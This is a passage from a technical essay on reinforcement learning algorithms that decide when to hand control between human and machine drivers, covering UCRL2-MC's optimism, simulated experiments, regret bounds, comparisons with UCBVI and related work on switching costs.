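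Suppose a driver's estimated action probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the expected costs-to-go after the three actions are (0, 2, 10), and the radius is 0.4. The algorithm adds half the radius, 0.2, to the probability of the lowest-cost action, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8. It then removes 0.2 from the others, starting with the highest-cost action. The third action loses 0.1, which brings its probability to 0, and the second loses the remaining 0.1. The result is (0.8, 0.2, 0), and the expected cost falls from 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6 to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

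(The formula for this step in Balazadeh and colleagues' appendix has a slip. It would give (0.8, 0, 0.1), which adds up to only 0.9. Their pseudocode for the UCRL2 comparison does the step correctly.)

The algorithm makes this adjustment first for the road's response to every action, and then for each agent's choice of action. On the simulated road, this takes about 200 million multiplications before every episode, which a computer can do easily. But the number grows with the square of the number of states, so a much more detailed description of the road would make the adjustment impractical.

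### Why optimism leads to exploration

Planning with the plain estimates can lead to a permanent mistake. Suppose the human has driven in some state only twice and steered towards a stone both times. The estimate would then be that the human always does so in that state. A switcher that planned with this estimate would leave the machine in control there from then on, so it would never collect the data to correct the estimate, even if the human had just been unlucky. UCRL2-MC's confidence radius is well above 2 after two visits, so its plan still allows for the human being a perfect driver.

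Optimism makes the algorithm favor agents it knows little about. If such an agent is as good as the plan assumed, trying it adds no extra cost. If it is worse, the resulting data shrink the confidence set and make the next plan more realistic. Jaksch and colleagues call this principle "optimism in the face of uncertainty". As long as the true probabilities are in the confidence sets, the planned cost is never higher than the true cost of the best switching policy, so the algorithm cannot dismiss that policy because of an overly pessimistic estimate.

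In the worked example, suppose the expected cost of using the machine is known to be 1.0. The human's estimated cost is 1.6, so the best guess is that the machine is better. But the human's optimistic cost is 0.4, so the algorithm chooses the human. If the estimates stay the same, it will keep choosing the human in that state until the radius falls below 0.12, when the human's optimistic cost rises above 1.0. By the formula above, that takes more than 10,000 visits, each with an expected cost 0.6 higher than the machine's, even though the initial guess was right.

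The exploration is at least selective. If the machine's expected cost in some state is known to be 0.1 and human control costs 0.2 per step, even a perfect human could not do better there, so the algorithm doesn't try the human. An algorithm that explored by choosing drivers randomly would keep trying the human in such states.

Uncertainty about the road can also delay exploration. While the road's radius is 2 or more for every action in a state, the algorithm plans as if every action leads to the best possible next state, so it makes no difference what either driver does. If the environment cost also depends only on the current cell, as in the driving simulation, the algorithm chooses between the drivers by their control and switching costs alone. If human control has a cost, it will leave the machine in control, however little it knows about the human. The algorithm has reason to switch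 to the human, who might act differently, only once the machine's driving has shown that its usual actions have bad results.

Optimism is also worrying in a car with people in it, because the minimisation removes probability from the worst outcomes first, and these are the collisions. After 1,000 observations of a driver in some state, when the radius is 0.39, it can remove up to 0.195. The plan could then treat a driver who steers into another car there 19 times in 100 as one who never does. UCRL2-MC has no separate limit on how dangerous a trial may be. It would be reasonable to use it in a simulator, or in a vehicle with an independent safety system that prevents collisions, but not to let it explore freely on a public road.

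### The simulated road

Balazadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on an endless three-lane road. The car stays in its lane if it steers left in the leftmost lane or right in the rightmost one. Nothing else on the road moves, including the other cars.

Each row has one of three traffic levels: no cars, light or heavy. The program samples each cell's type independently. At every traffic level, a cell is grass with probability 0.2 and stone with probability 0.1. It contains a car with probability 0.1 in light traffic and 0.2 in heavy traffic. All other cells are plain road.

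From one row to the next, the traffic level stays the same with probability 0.99 if there are no cars or traffic is heavy, and with probability 0.98 if it is light. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring level. Each episode lasts ten steps and starts at one of the three traffic levels, chosen with equal probability.

The machine learned to drive with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on roads that started without traffic. Traffic had a 1% chance of appearing at each row, so it would appear in fewer than one in ten drives of this length. The machine therefore drives close to optimally on empty roads but has had little practice at avoiding cars.

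In the single-team experiment, the simulated human judges the cells ahead with a noise level of 2. If that is the standard deviation of the error, the human picks a grass cell over a road cell about 24% of the time, a stone over a road cell about 8% of the time, and a car over a road cell about once in 5,000 choices.

With these numbers, the two drivers complement each other by design. The simulated human often ends up on the grass but almost never hits a car, because a car's cost of 10 is large relative to the noise. The machine avoids grass and stones well but handles cars badly. The experiment tests whether the algorithm can discover this complementarity when it starts with no information about either driver or about how common each type of cell is.

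### What the algorithm learned

The experiment had two settings, one with penalties of 0.2 per step of human control and 0.1 per change of driver, and one with no penalties.

Balazadeh and colleagues show sample drives from around episodes 5, 500 and 3,000. In the later drives, the algorithm relies on the machine when there is little traffic and switches to the human when there is more. They also ran the switching policy on 500 sampled roads for each starting traffic level, and the human's share of control rose with the traffic.

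The algorithm learned who was better at what, but it needed many drives to do so. Three thousand episodes are 30,000 steps, which at one second per step would be more than eight hours of driving with the same person. The full experiment of 20,000 episodes would take about 55 hours.

The simulation provides less evidence about handing over control in advance, which was a main reason for using an MDP. The traffic level stays the same in nearly nine out of ten episodes, so a good policy can mostly choose a driver to suit the traffic at the start and then respond to the obstacles directly ahead. It seldom has to hand over because traffic is about to get dense. A longer road with frequent changes of traffic would have tested planning better.

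The experiment compared UCRL2-MC over 20,000 episodes with the human alone, the machine alone and a variant of UCRL2 for fixed-length episodes that works on the augmented MDP. The variant and UCRL2-MC had comparable total regret in both cost settings, so UCRL2-MC's separate confidence sets for the drivers and the road brought no clear benefit for a single team.

These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's radii. By episode 3,000, the average state-action pair has had about five visits, but the road's radius falls below 2 only after about 690 visits. Few pairs in heavy traffic would have had that many. With a penalty of 0.2 per step for human control, the algorithm should still have left the machine in control almost everywhere, but it was already handing over to the human.

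The printed radius for the UCRL2 variant is far wider still, because it multiplies the logarithm by the number of states. With the numbers from the table of radii, it is about 23 after 1,000 visits and falls below 2 only after more than 130,000 visits to a single combination of state and driver, while the whole experiment had 200,000 steps.

The simulations therefore probably used narrower confidence sets than the formulas give, although the paper does not describe this. Narrowing them would be sensible in practice, since the formulas are extremely conservative. But the regret guarantee holds for the wide sets, so the experiment would show that a less conservative version of the algorithm works on this road, without testing the version the theorem covers. The comparison with UCRL2 would also depend on how much each algorithm's sets were narrowed.

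### Why the solo drivers' regret is a straight line

The regret of the human alone and of the machine alone grew linearly because each driver's policy was fixed and fell short of the best switching policy by the same expected amount in every episode. Balazadeh and colleagues attribute the linear growth to "a lack of exploration", which is not quite right.

Exploration is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid linear regret. If the machine had been the better choice in every state, leaving it in control would have produced no regret, without any exploration. A switcher that tossed a coin at every step would explore both drivers forever, but its regret would still grow linearly because it would never use the data it collected. The learning algorithms' regret curves flatten because the algorithms change their policy in response to the data.

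Beating either driver alone is also fairly easy in this experiment. Given enough episodes, any learner that gets close to the best switching policy will outperform a fixed driver that is worse than that policy. A harder baseline would have been a simple rule such as "the machine drives on empty roads and the human drives in traffic". This rule needs no confidence sets or planning, and it might do well on a road where traffic rarely changes and each driver's strengths depend mainly on the traffic level. Balazadeh and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from planning ahead and how much from matching the driver to the traffic.

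## Regret bounds for one team and for many teams

In the driving simulation, the regret of UCRL2-MC grew more and more slowly. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that this must eventually happen for any finite numbers of states, actions and agents. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(T)\;\le\;\rho_1 L\sqrt{|A||S||D|\,T\,\log\frac{|S||D|T}{\delta}}\;+\;\rho_2 L|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\,\log\frac{|S||A|T}{\delta}}.$$

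The constants $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ do not depend on the problem, and the proof gives them as 13 and 12.

The term with $\rho_1$ accounts for the regret from learning how the agents behave, and the term with $\rho_2$ accounts for the regret from learning how the environment responds. Ignoring logarithms, each term is $L$ times the square root of the product of $T$, the number of distributions to learn, and the number of outcomes in each. The agents have $|S||D|$ distributions over $|A|$ actions. The environment has $|S||A|$ distributions over $|S|$ next states, so $|S|$ is squared in the product and comes outside the square root. On the simulated road, the number of distributions times the number of outcomes is 11,250 for the drivers and about 10.5 million for the environment, so the environment's term is about 30 times as large as the agents' term.

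Both terms grow with the square root of $T$. Running the system four times as long therefore roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per step.

The proof assumes that the environment, control and switching costs of a single step add up to less than 1. A step in the driving simulation can cost up to 10.3, when the car is on a cell with another car and the human has just taken over. To apply the theorem, one would divide every cost by slightly more than 10.3, which doesn't change the best policy, and then multiply the regret by the same number.

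### Where the square root comes from

The regret of an episode compares the true cost of the policy in use with that of the best switching policy, which is unknown. Because planning is optimistic, the planned cost is no higher than the best policy's true cost whenever the confidence sets contain the true probabilities. The regret is then at most the difference between the current policy's true cost and its planned cost, which are costs of the same policy under two different sets of probabilities.

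That gap depends on how wrong the plan's probabilities were along the path the car took. The true distribution and the planned one are both within a radius β of the estimate, so the plan can have misplaced at most β of probability. Misplaced probability can change the rest of the episode's cost by at most $L$, because there are at most $L$ steps with costs below 1. Adding this up over the steps gives, for episode $k$,

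$$\text{regret}_k\;\le\;L\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\min\{1,\beta_D^k(s_t,d_t)\}+\sum_{t=1}^{L}\min\{1,\beta^k(s_t,a_t)\}\right].$$

The expectation is over the states, agents and actions that occur under the policy, so uncertainty about situations the car never enters does not add to the regret.

Each radius shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. For a single pair of state and driver, the sum $1+1/\sqrt2+1/\sqrt3+\dots$ is about 18.6 after 100 visits and about 198.5 after 10,000, so a hundred times as many visits add up to only about eleven times as much. In general the sum is at most $2\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. With many pairs, the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and for $W$ pairs and $T$ steps it is then at most $2\sqrt{WT}$. Multiplying by $L$ and by the numerators of the radii gives the two terms of the theorem. (The proof also pays a factor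 of $\sqrt2$ and a small extra term because the algorithm updates its counts only between episodes.)

The remaining case is that some confidence set does not contain the true value. The probability of this is at most $\delta/t^6$, which is small except near the start. The proof therefore assumes the maximum possible regret for the first $\sqrt{K/L}$ episodes. In the driving experiment, with 20,000 episodes of ten steps, these are the first 44 episodes, and their regret cannot exceed 440 even if every set is wrong. In later episodes, the failure probabilities are so small that their sum over all episodes and all possible values of $T$ stays below $\delta$.

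### A bound that takes a billion steps to say anything

When step costs are below 1, total regret cannot exceed $T$. A regret bound above $T$ therefore holds for every algorithm, including one that always picks the worse driver.

The driving experiment had 200,000 steps. Without its constant and logarithm, the environment's term is

$$L|S|\sqrt{|A|T}=10\times1{,}875\times\sqrt{600{,}000}\approx14.5\text{ million},$$

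which is more than 70 times the worst possible regret. It falls below $T$ only after about a billion steps, or 33 years of driving at one step per second. With the constants and logarithms included and δ = 0.1, the full bound needs more than six trillion steps.

The 14.5 million becomes about 150 million in the original cost units. In this experiment, Balazadeh and colleagues measured a total regret below 100,000, even for the human or the machine driving alone. The flattening curves in their plots are consistent with the theorem, but it does not explain why they flatten so early.

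Part of the slack in the bound comes from two worst-case assumptions. The theorem allows any state to follow any other, but on this simulated road at most 192 states can follow any given action. Replacing 1,875 outcomes with 192 would cut the bound by a factor of about three. The factor $L$ also accounts for the possibility that one misjudged probability harms the whole episode. On this road, the program draws each row of cells afresh, so a bad steering decision has most of its harmful effect at the next step. Even without either assumption, the bound would still exceed $T$ at 200,000 steps.

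The theorem is therefore useful as a long-run guarantee that the average regret per step goes to zero, whatever the drivers and the road are like. It would not help a company decide how many hours of supervised driving to schedule.

### UCRL2 has the better bound for one team

The natural comparison is UCRL2 applied to the augmented MDP. Balazadeh and colleagues give its bound as

$$R(T)\;\le\;\rho L|S|\sqrt{|D|\,T\,\log\frac{|S||D|T}{\delta}}.$$

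(This gives UCRL2 some help. It has to know that the previous driver has no effect on where the car goes next, or it would have more distributions to learn.)

The main difference from UCRL2-MC is that $|D|$ replaces $|A|$, because UCRL2 learns a distribution over next states for each driver instead of each action. With two drivers and three actions, UCRL2 has fewer of these hard-to-learn distributions to estimate, and it doesn't have to estimate separately how the drivers steer. Splitting the problem in two, as UCRL2-MC does, therefore makes the guarantee slightly worse for a single team, but would make it better for a team with many more agents than actions, such as five drivers sharing a car that can only go left, straight or right.

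### Sharing what the teams learn about the road

The case for splitting is stronger when many teams use the same road. Suppose there are $N$ teams, each with its own drivers, and each drives $T$ steps. Every team runs its own copy of UCRL2-MC with separate confidence sets for its drivers, but all the copies share one set of counts for the road. The total regret over all teams is then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

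$$R(T,N)\;\le\;\rho_1 NL\sqrt{|A||S||D|\,T\,\log\frac{|S||D|T}{\delta}}\;+\;\rho_2L|S|\sqrt{|A|\,NT\,\log\frac{|S||A|T}{\delta}}.$$

The agents' term is $N$ times what it was for one team, because nothing learned about one driver carries over to another. The environment's term grows only with $\sqrt N$, because the teams pool $NT$ steps of data about the road, so each team's share of this term shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

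UCRL2 cannot share in this way, because its estimates mix the driver with the road, so its bound for $N$ teams is simply $N$ times its bound for one. Leaving out constants and logarithms and dividing one bound by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{bound for UCRL2-MC}}{\text{bound for UCRL2}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{N|D|}}+\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{|S|}}.$$

For one driving team this is 1.22 + 0.04 = 1.26. For two teams it is 0.91, and for ten it is 0.43. It can't fall below 0.04, however many teams there are, because each team still has to learn about its own drivers.

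Balazadeh and colleagues use the example of a car manufacturer that collects data from millions of drivers and gives each one a personal switching policy. Their result requires the environment's probabilities to be the same for all teams. Cars in a snowy city and cars in a dry one would violate this requirement, and pooling their data would give wrong estimates for both. The manufacturer could add the weather or the region to the state, but each addition would split the pooled data into smaller parts.

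### Ten driving teams

Balazadeh and colleagues tested sharing road estimates among ten teams on the simulated road over 5,000 episodes. The simulated humans' noise levels were drawn uniformly between 0 and 4, so some judged the road almost perfectly and others poorly. Every team had the same machine. UCRL2-MC with shared estimates had clearly lower total regret than ten separate copies of UCRL2, whether or not human control and switching were penalized.

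This result agrees in direction with the ratio of 0.43, but the bounds are again far too large to explain it. For ten teams and 50,000 steps each, they are about 25 million for UCRL2-MC and 59 million for UCRL2, but regret cannot exceed 500,000. As with the single team, the comparison probably also depends on how much the programmers narrowed each algorithm's confidence sets.

All ten teams in the test had the same machine, so they could also have pooled their data about how it steers. Instead, each copy of the algorithm kept its own estimates. According to the theory, pooling this data would have helped little, because the drivers account for only 0.04 of the 0.43.

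### RiverSwim

The other test is RiverSwim, a small standard problem from Strehl and Littman. A swimmer moves along six positions in a river. Swimming left is easy, while swimming right is against the current and often fails. The cost per step is 0 at the right-hand end, 0.995 at the left-hand end, and 1 everywhere in between. The best plan is to always swim right, but a learner gets almost no benefit from this until it reaches the right-hand end.

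Each team had two agents, one that swam right with probability $p$ and one that swam right with probability $1-p$, and $p$ was drawn at random for each team. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the control and switching costs were zero. Balazadeh and colleagues ran 20,000 episodes for each number of teams from three to ten, repeated each run five times, and then ran 100 teams for 10,000 episodes.

| Experiment | Ratio of the bounds | Measured ratio of regrets |
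|---|---|---|
| Driving, 1 team | 1.26 | about 1 |
| Driving, 10 teams | 0.43 | clearly below 1 |
| RiverSwim, 3 teams | 1.15 | below 0.6 |
| RiverSwim, 10 teams | 0.89 | below 0.6 |
| RiverSwim, 100 teams | 0.68 | clearly below 1 |

For three RiverSwim teams, UCRL2 has the smaller regret bound, but UCRL2-MC's regret was at most slightly more than half of UCRL2's. An upper bound only limits how large an algorithm's regret can be, so the ratio of two bounds need not match the ratio of the regrets.

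A less favorable explanation for UCRL2-MC's lead is that it used tighter confidence sets than UCRL2. With the paper's formulas and δ = 0.1, the radius of the UCRL2 variant in RiverSwim is about three times as large as either of UCRL2-MC's for the same number of visits, because it comes from a looser inequality. Adding up these radii instead of comparing the simplified bounds gives ratios of about 0.56 for three teams and 0.47 for ten, which fit the measurements much better. If so, part of UCRL2-MC's lead comes from tighter confidence sets, which UCRL2 could use too.

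This cannot be the full explanation, however. The same calculation gives 0.71 for a single team, but a separate test with one RiverSwim team of two agents measured a ratio of roughly 1. The ratio dropped between one team and three, and sharing is the likely cause.

RiverSwim is also a weak test of switching. Each agent behaves the same way in every position, so the best policy is essentially to keep the agent that swims right more often in control. The test measures how quickly the algorithms identify the better of two agents, and no handovers are needed after that.

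Balazadeh and colleagues also ran two tests that varied the size of a single team's problem. To increase the number of actions, they let the switching policy choose an agent for several steps at once, so that a block of four steps counted as one of 16 possible actions. UCRL2-MC did worse relative to UCRL2, as the theory predicts, but by less than predicted. Their explanation is that one agent always swam right and the other always left, so only two of the 16 actions occurred, and the algorithm has nothing to learn about actions that nobody takes. They think a more careful proof could replace $|A|$ with the number of actions the agents use. When they instead increased the number of agents in the team to ten, UCRL2-MC outperformed UCRL2, because UCRL2 has to learn another set of distributions over next states for every new agent.

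### Is UCRL2 a strong enough rival?

By 2022 there were better algorithms than UCRL2 for tasks of fixed length, and Balazadeh and colleagues did not test any of them.

The best known is UCBVI, which *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced five years earlier. It is also optimistic, but it doesn't need an accurate estimate of every transition probability, because choosing between two drivers requires only the average cost-to-go after each choice, a single number. Suppose the cost-to-go lies between 0 and 10 and the algorithm has observed 1,000 outcomes. At an error level of one in a thousand, a standard margin of error for the average is then about 0.6, regardless of the number of possible states. UCRL2-MC's radius for the road after 1,000 visits is 1.66, so its plan can put 0.83 of the probability in the wrong place, which can shift the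 average by up to 8.3.

UCBVI adds the margin of error to its estimates as a bonus for rarely tried choices. In its more refined version, the bonus is smaller where the cost-to-go varies little from one outcome to the next. For an MDP with $\bar S$ states and $\bar A$ actions, Azar and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{L\bar S\bar A\,T}+L^2\bar S^2\bar A+L\sqrt T,$$

without constants and logarithms. The augmented MDP for the simulated road has 3,750 states, each a pair of road state and previous driver, and two actions. UCBVI assumes that the immediate cost of each action is known. That holds here because the environment cost depends only on the cell the car is already on. If it also depended on what the driver did, UCBVI would have to estimate it, which Azar and colleagues say is not a real difficulty.

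At 200,000 steps, the first term is about 122,000, which is below the worst possible regret and about 120 times smaller than UCRL2-MC's 14.5 million. But the middle term, which does not grow with $T$, is 2.8 billion. It accounts for the early steps, before the algorithm has seen enough of the MDP for the averages to be reliable. This term makes UCBVI's guarantee uninformative for the first 2.8 billion steps of the driving task, an even longer period than for UCRL2-MC.

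*Settling the sample complexity of online reinforcement learning* (2024) later removed this start-up term for tasks of fixed length. The remaining bound has the form $L\sqrt{\bar S\bar A\,T}$, which Gao, Xie and colleagues describe in *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) as the best possible rate when the transition probabilities may differ between the steps of an episode. On the driving task, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls below $T$ after 750,000 steps, which is less than four times the length of the actual experiment. UCRL2-MC's bound requires about 5,000 times that length.

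By these bounds, UCRL2-MC does not catch up with the algorithms that share nothing between teams, however many teams share data. Even if the road were perfectly known, each team's bound would still include the agents' term, $L\sqrt{|A||S||D|T}$. On the driving task, that term alone is 3.9 times UCBVI's leading term and 1.2 times the bound without a start-up term. UCRL2-MC gains so much from sharing because most of its effort goes into learning whole distributions over 1,875 next states. An algorithm that learns one average for each driver in each state would gain less, because it has less to learn and the average depends on the driver, so it must be learned anew for each one.

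Sharing road data could still help the newer algorithms early on, when most of the uncertainty is about the road. A promising combination would keep the 2-layer MDP and the shared data but estimate average costs-to-go as UCBVI does. Without such a test, the experiments support only the claim that, when several teams pool their data, separating the drivers from the road beats one older algorithm that does not separate them.

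Azar and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{L\bar S\bar A\,T}$ on every MDP. But the MDPs that force this much regret need not be switching problems. In a switching problem, steering the same way has the same effect whichever driver does it, and an algorithm could use such regularities to get below this bound.

### Does a switching cost make learning harder?

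The switching cost enters the bounds for UCRL2-MC only by counting towards the limit of 1 on the cost of a step. This may look suspicious, since exploring means trying the other driver, and every trial requires a handover.

The simplest setting for studying this is a bandit, a problem with only one state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward or cost of the arm it picked. Each switch between arms adds a fixed cost. If each arm's results come from a fixed distribution, the switching cost does not matter in the long run. This result goes back to Agrawal and colleagues (1988), and Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, recover it as a special case of a general theory. They turn the bandit into an MDP whose state is the arm in use, just as the previous driver can be included in the state.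 For any learner that does well on every such bandit, regret must grow at least as fast as a constant times $\log T$, and the constant does not depend on the switching cost.

A learner can reduce handovers by grouping its trials. If it needs 1,000 trials of the human to be sure that the machine is better, running them in ten blocks of 100 takes 20 handovers instead of up to 2,000. As $T$ grows, the learner can make the blocks longer, so that the handovers' share of the regret approaches zero.

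(A regret of order $\log T$ does not contradict the bounds of order $\sqrt T$ above. The logarithm describes one fixed problem as $T$ goes to infinity, while the square root has to hold for all problems at once, including those in which two options are so similar that telling them apart takes almost the whole experiment.)

The result is encouraging for a car, but limited. In a bandit, the best policy never switches, so all switching is exploration, whereas the best policy on a road hands over control when traffic changes and depends on the switching cost. Bunching trials is also harder on a road, because the switcher can try the human in heavy traffic only while there is heavy traffic. Boone and Maillard's general lower bound covers MDPs in which every state can be reached from every other, but they prove that computing its constant is intractable in general. An asymptotic result also doesn't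 describe the first few thousand episodes, when handovers for exploration could well dominate.

The answer is different in the adversarial version of the problem, where an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm fixes all the costs in advance instead of drawing them from stable distributions. Regret is measured against the best single arm in hindsight. The learner can still keep its regret to the order of $\sqrt T$ if there are no switching costs, but Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that the best achievable rate with them is $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. When $T$ grows a million-fold, $\sqrt T$ grows a thousand-fold and $T^{2/3}$ grows ten-thousand-fold.

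In the hard cases, the costs of both arms drift up and down together, with a small constant gap between them. Watching one arm for a long time then reveals almost nothing about the gap, because the learner cannot tell a bad arm from a bad period. It has to switch arms to compare them. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) quantifies the resulting tradeoff. If the learner switches about $T^{2/3}$ times, the switches alone cost about $T^{2/3}$. If it switches much less often, it cannot identify the better arm and loses about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, which also adds up to about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds.

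Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the exact rate up to constants. For $K$ arms (here $K$ is not the number of episodes), it is the smaller of $T$ and

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)}.$$

The standard method divided time into blocks and played one arm throughout each. Gan improved on it by switching arms a few times at random moments within each block and giving the most weight to the observations just before and after a switch, when drift has had the least time to affect the comparison. This would be risky with human drivers, because a person's driving is least typical in the seconds after a handover.

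UCRL2-MC's guarantee applies only in the stable case, where the drivers and the road follow fixed probabilities. It no longer holds if a driver tires over the weeks or if the traffic changes in ways the state does not record. The adversarial results show that no algorithm can then guarantee a regret rate of $\sqrt T$ in general, even against the modest benchmark of the best single driver.

### When the unused controllers' costs can be calculated

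Learning is slow in the adversarial bandit because the learner sees only the cost of the arm it chose. In control problems, the learner sometimes has more information. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) studies a physical system that can run under any of $N$ controllers while subject to unknown disturbances. It assumes that the learner knows how the system responds to its inputs and sees the full cost function after each step. The learner can then work out the effect of the disturbance from the observed motion, simulate the other controllers under the same disturbance, and calculate their costs without running them on the real system.

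This turns the task into the experts problem, in which a learner chooses one of $N$ advisers at each step and then sees how all of them would have done. Nakamura and colleagues use a standard method called Hedge, which gives each controller a probability proportional to $e^{-\eta\times\text{its total cost so far}}$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the learner reacts. With $\eta = 0.5$, two controllers with total costs of 10 and 12 get probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the gap widens to 3, the probabilities become 82% and 18%.

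Drawing a new controller from these probabilities at every step would cause frequent switching. In the example, the controller would have a 35% chance of changing between the two steps. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this with lazy sampling. A controller whose probability has risen stays in use, and one whose probability has fallen from 27% to 18% stays in use with probability 18/27, or about two thirds. Each controller is still in use with the probability that Hedge assigns to it, but the chance of a switch falls to about 9%.

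The method sets a minimum time for which each controller must stay in charge, because fast switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, compared with $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}$ for earlier algorithms whose only feedback was the costs they incurred. In simulations with four controllers, the method had much lower regret than one of those earlier algorithms. In a second simulation, designed to provoke rapid switching, removing the minimum time greatly increased regret and made the system's swings larger.

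*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) reaches the same rate for known linear systems with a different algorithm. It computes the path the system would have taken under each candidate policy, follows a weighted average of these paths, and steers the system back to the average whenever the average shifts. The switching cost is the physical cost of moving the system from one path to another, so nobody has to choose it, and it is small when the paths are close together. But the system may receive inputs that none of the candidate policies would have chosen, so this is closer to blended control than to handing control to one agent at a time.

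One obstacle to applying these results to a car with a human driver is that the switcher can learn how the human drives only by giving them control. A machine's program, by contrast, can compute what it would have done at any moment while the human was driving, so the switcher could learn the machine's policy without ever giving it control. UCRL2-MC does not use this information, and learns about the machine only from the steps on which the machine drove.

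The other obstacle is that the standards of comparison differ. Nakamura and colleagues measure regret against the best single controller. On the simulated road, that would be whichever of the two drivers does better alone over the whole experiment, and a switcher that always left that driver in control would have no regret. Balazadeh and colleagues measure regret against the best way of switching, which is a harder standard whenever the drivers have different strengths.

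### Policy updates are not handovers

The phrase "low switching cost" has another meaning in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues use it for a learner that rarely replaces its policy between episodes. This is useful in medicine, for example, where experts may have to approve every new treatment policy, so revising the policy after each patient would be impractical. Gao and colleagues' algorithm updates its policy only when the data have become substantially more informative than at the last update, and the number of updates over $K$ episodes grows only with $\log K$.

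An update of this kind need not cause a handover, and a switching policy that never changes can still pass control back and forth at every step. The cost $c_x$ applies to handovers within an episode. UCRL2-MC computes a new policy before each episode and does not try to limit the number of updates.

A manufacturer might well care about both if a regulator had to approve each new switching policy before it went into cars. For ordinary MDPs with finitely many states, Gao and colleagues' limit on the number of updates is of order $L\bar S\bar A\log K$. On the driving task, that is about 740,000 updates, which is more than the experiment's 20,000 episodes.

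## When switching beats either agent acting alone

A learner with little regret gets close to the best switching policy, but that policy may not have been worth learning. Switching well between two drivers may work much better than using the better driver alone, or no better. The best switching policy is, almost by definition, no worse than either agent alone. Whether it is strictly better depends on the agents and on the penalty for a handover. Whether a learned policy is still better after counting the losses incurred while learning it also depends on how long the system will be in use.

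### The best policy can always leave one agent in control

Always letting the human drive and always letting the machine drive are both switching policies. The best switching policy is the one with the lowest expected cost, so it cannot do worse than either. This holds even if one agent is hopeless, because the best policy then never uses it.

The comparison depends on who was in control just before the episode starts. In the three-step traffic example, the best policy has an expected cost of 4.475 when traffic is busy and the machine has been driving. A human already at the wheel could drive all three steps at a cost of 3. But switching to the human adds 1.5, so human driving from the same starting point has a total cost of 4.5, slightly more than the best policy.

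The guarantee is about the total cost that the designer defined, which includes the cost of human effort. The policy with the lowest total cost can therefore have more collisions than the human driving alone, if it reduces human driving enough. A reader told that switching is at least as good as the human driver may well think only of collisions.

### Savings against switching costs

A formula for the gain from switching follows from the cost function of Balazadeh and colleagues, although they do not state it. Take the machine alone as the baseline, and suppose that it is in control when the episode begins. Let $V^M_t(s)$ be its expected cost-to-go if it drives from step $t$ to the end. If the human takes one step in state $s$ and the machine drives from then on, the expected cost changes by

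$$A_t(s)=c_c(H)+\sum_a p_H(a\mid s)\Big(c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^M_{t+1}(s')\Big)-V^M_t(s),$$

leaving handover costs aside. A negative value means that the human's step saves something. The expected total cost of any switching policy π is then

$$J(\pi)=V^M_1(s_1)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t:\,d_t=H}A_t(s_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L}c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\Big].$$

To see why, suppose we forecast the drive's total cost at each step by adding the environment and control costs so far to the machine's cost-to-go from the current state. At the start, the forecast is the cost of the machine driving alone. At the end, it is the actual total, excluding switching costs. A step by the machine leaves the forecast unchanged on average, because the forecast is calculated as if the machine drives the rest of the way. A step by the human changes it by $A_t(s_t)$ on average. Adding up these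 changes and the switching costs gives the formula, which is a version of the performance difference lemma from reinforcement learning.

Switching therefore beats the machine alone exactly when the expected savings on the human's steps exceed the expected switching costs. It must also beat the human alone, which requires the machine's steps to save more, relative to the human's cost-to-go, than the switching costs. The harder comparison is always with the agent that has the lower expected cost when acting alone.

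If $A_t(s)$ is never negative, in any state or at any step, no switching policy can beat the machine, even if handovers are free. But if the machine, acting alone, sometimes reaches a state where a single human step saves more than it costs to hand over and back, a policy that calls the human only in that state beats the machine.

### What happens after the step

A myopic rule fails because it ignores where a step leaves the car. Judging a human step by assuming that the machine takes over afterwards can also mislead. Suppose the machine would finish the drive at a cost of 4. The human would incur no cost on the current step but would steer into a narrow lane, where the machine's remaining cost is 8. If the human can get through the lane at a cost of 1, the first human step has an $A$ of +4 and the second has an $A$ of 1 − 8 = −7. The first step looks like a mistake by itself, but together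 the two steps save 3, so the savings have to be added up over the whole stretch of human control.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) encountered the same difficulty in chess in *Modeling the Centaur*. They paired Maia, a program that learned from human games and plays like a strong amateur, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. The two played as a team against a third program, Stockfish. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, a "manager" decided whose move to play. There were no human participants, and there was no penalty for changing players. Scores are averages over 1,000 games, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

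| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| A strong chess engine as manager | up to 0.501 |
| A learned manager | 0.5435 |
| An approximate oracle | 0.799 |

The strongest version of the engine would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself. As a manager, it rated each proposed move as if it would play the rest of the game, but Maia and Leela had to play the remaining moves. A move that is excellent for a very strong player can be poor for a player who will not find the follow-up.

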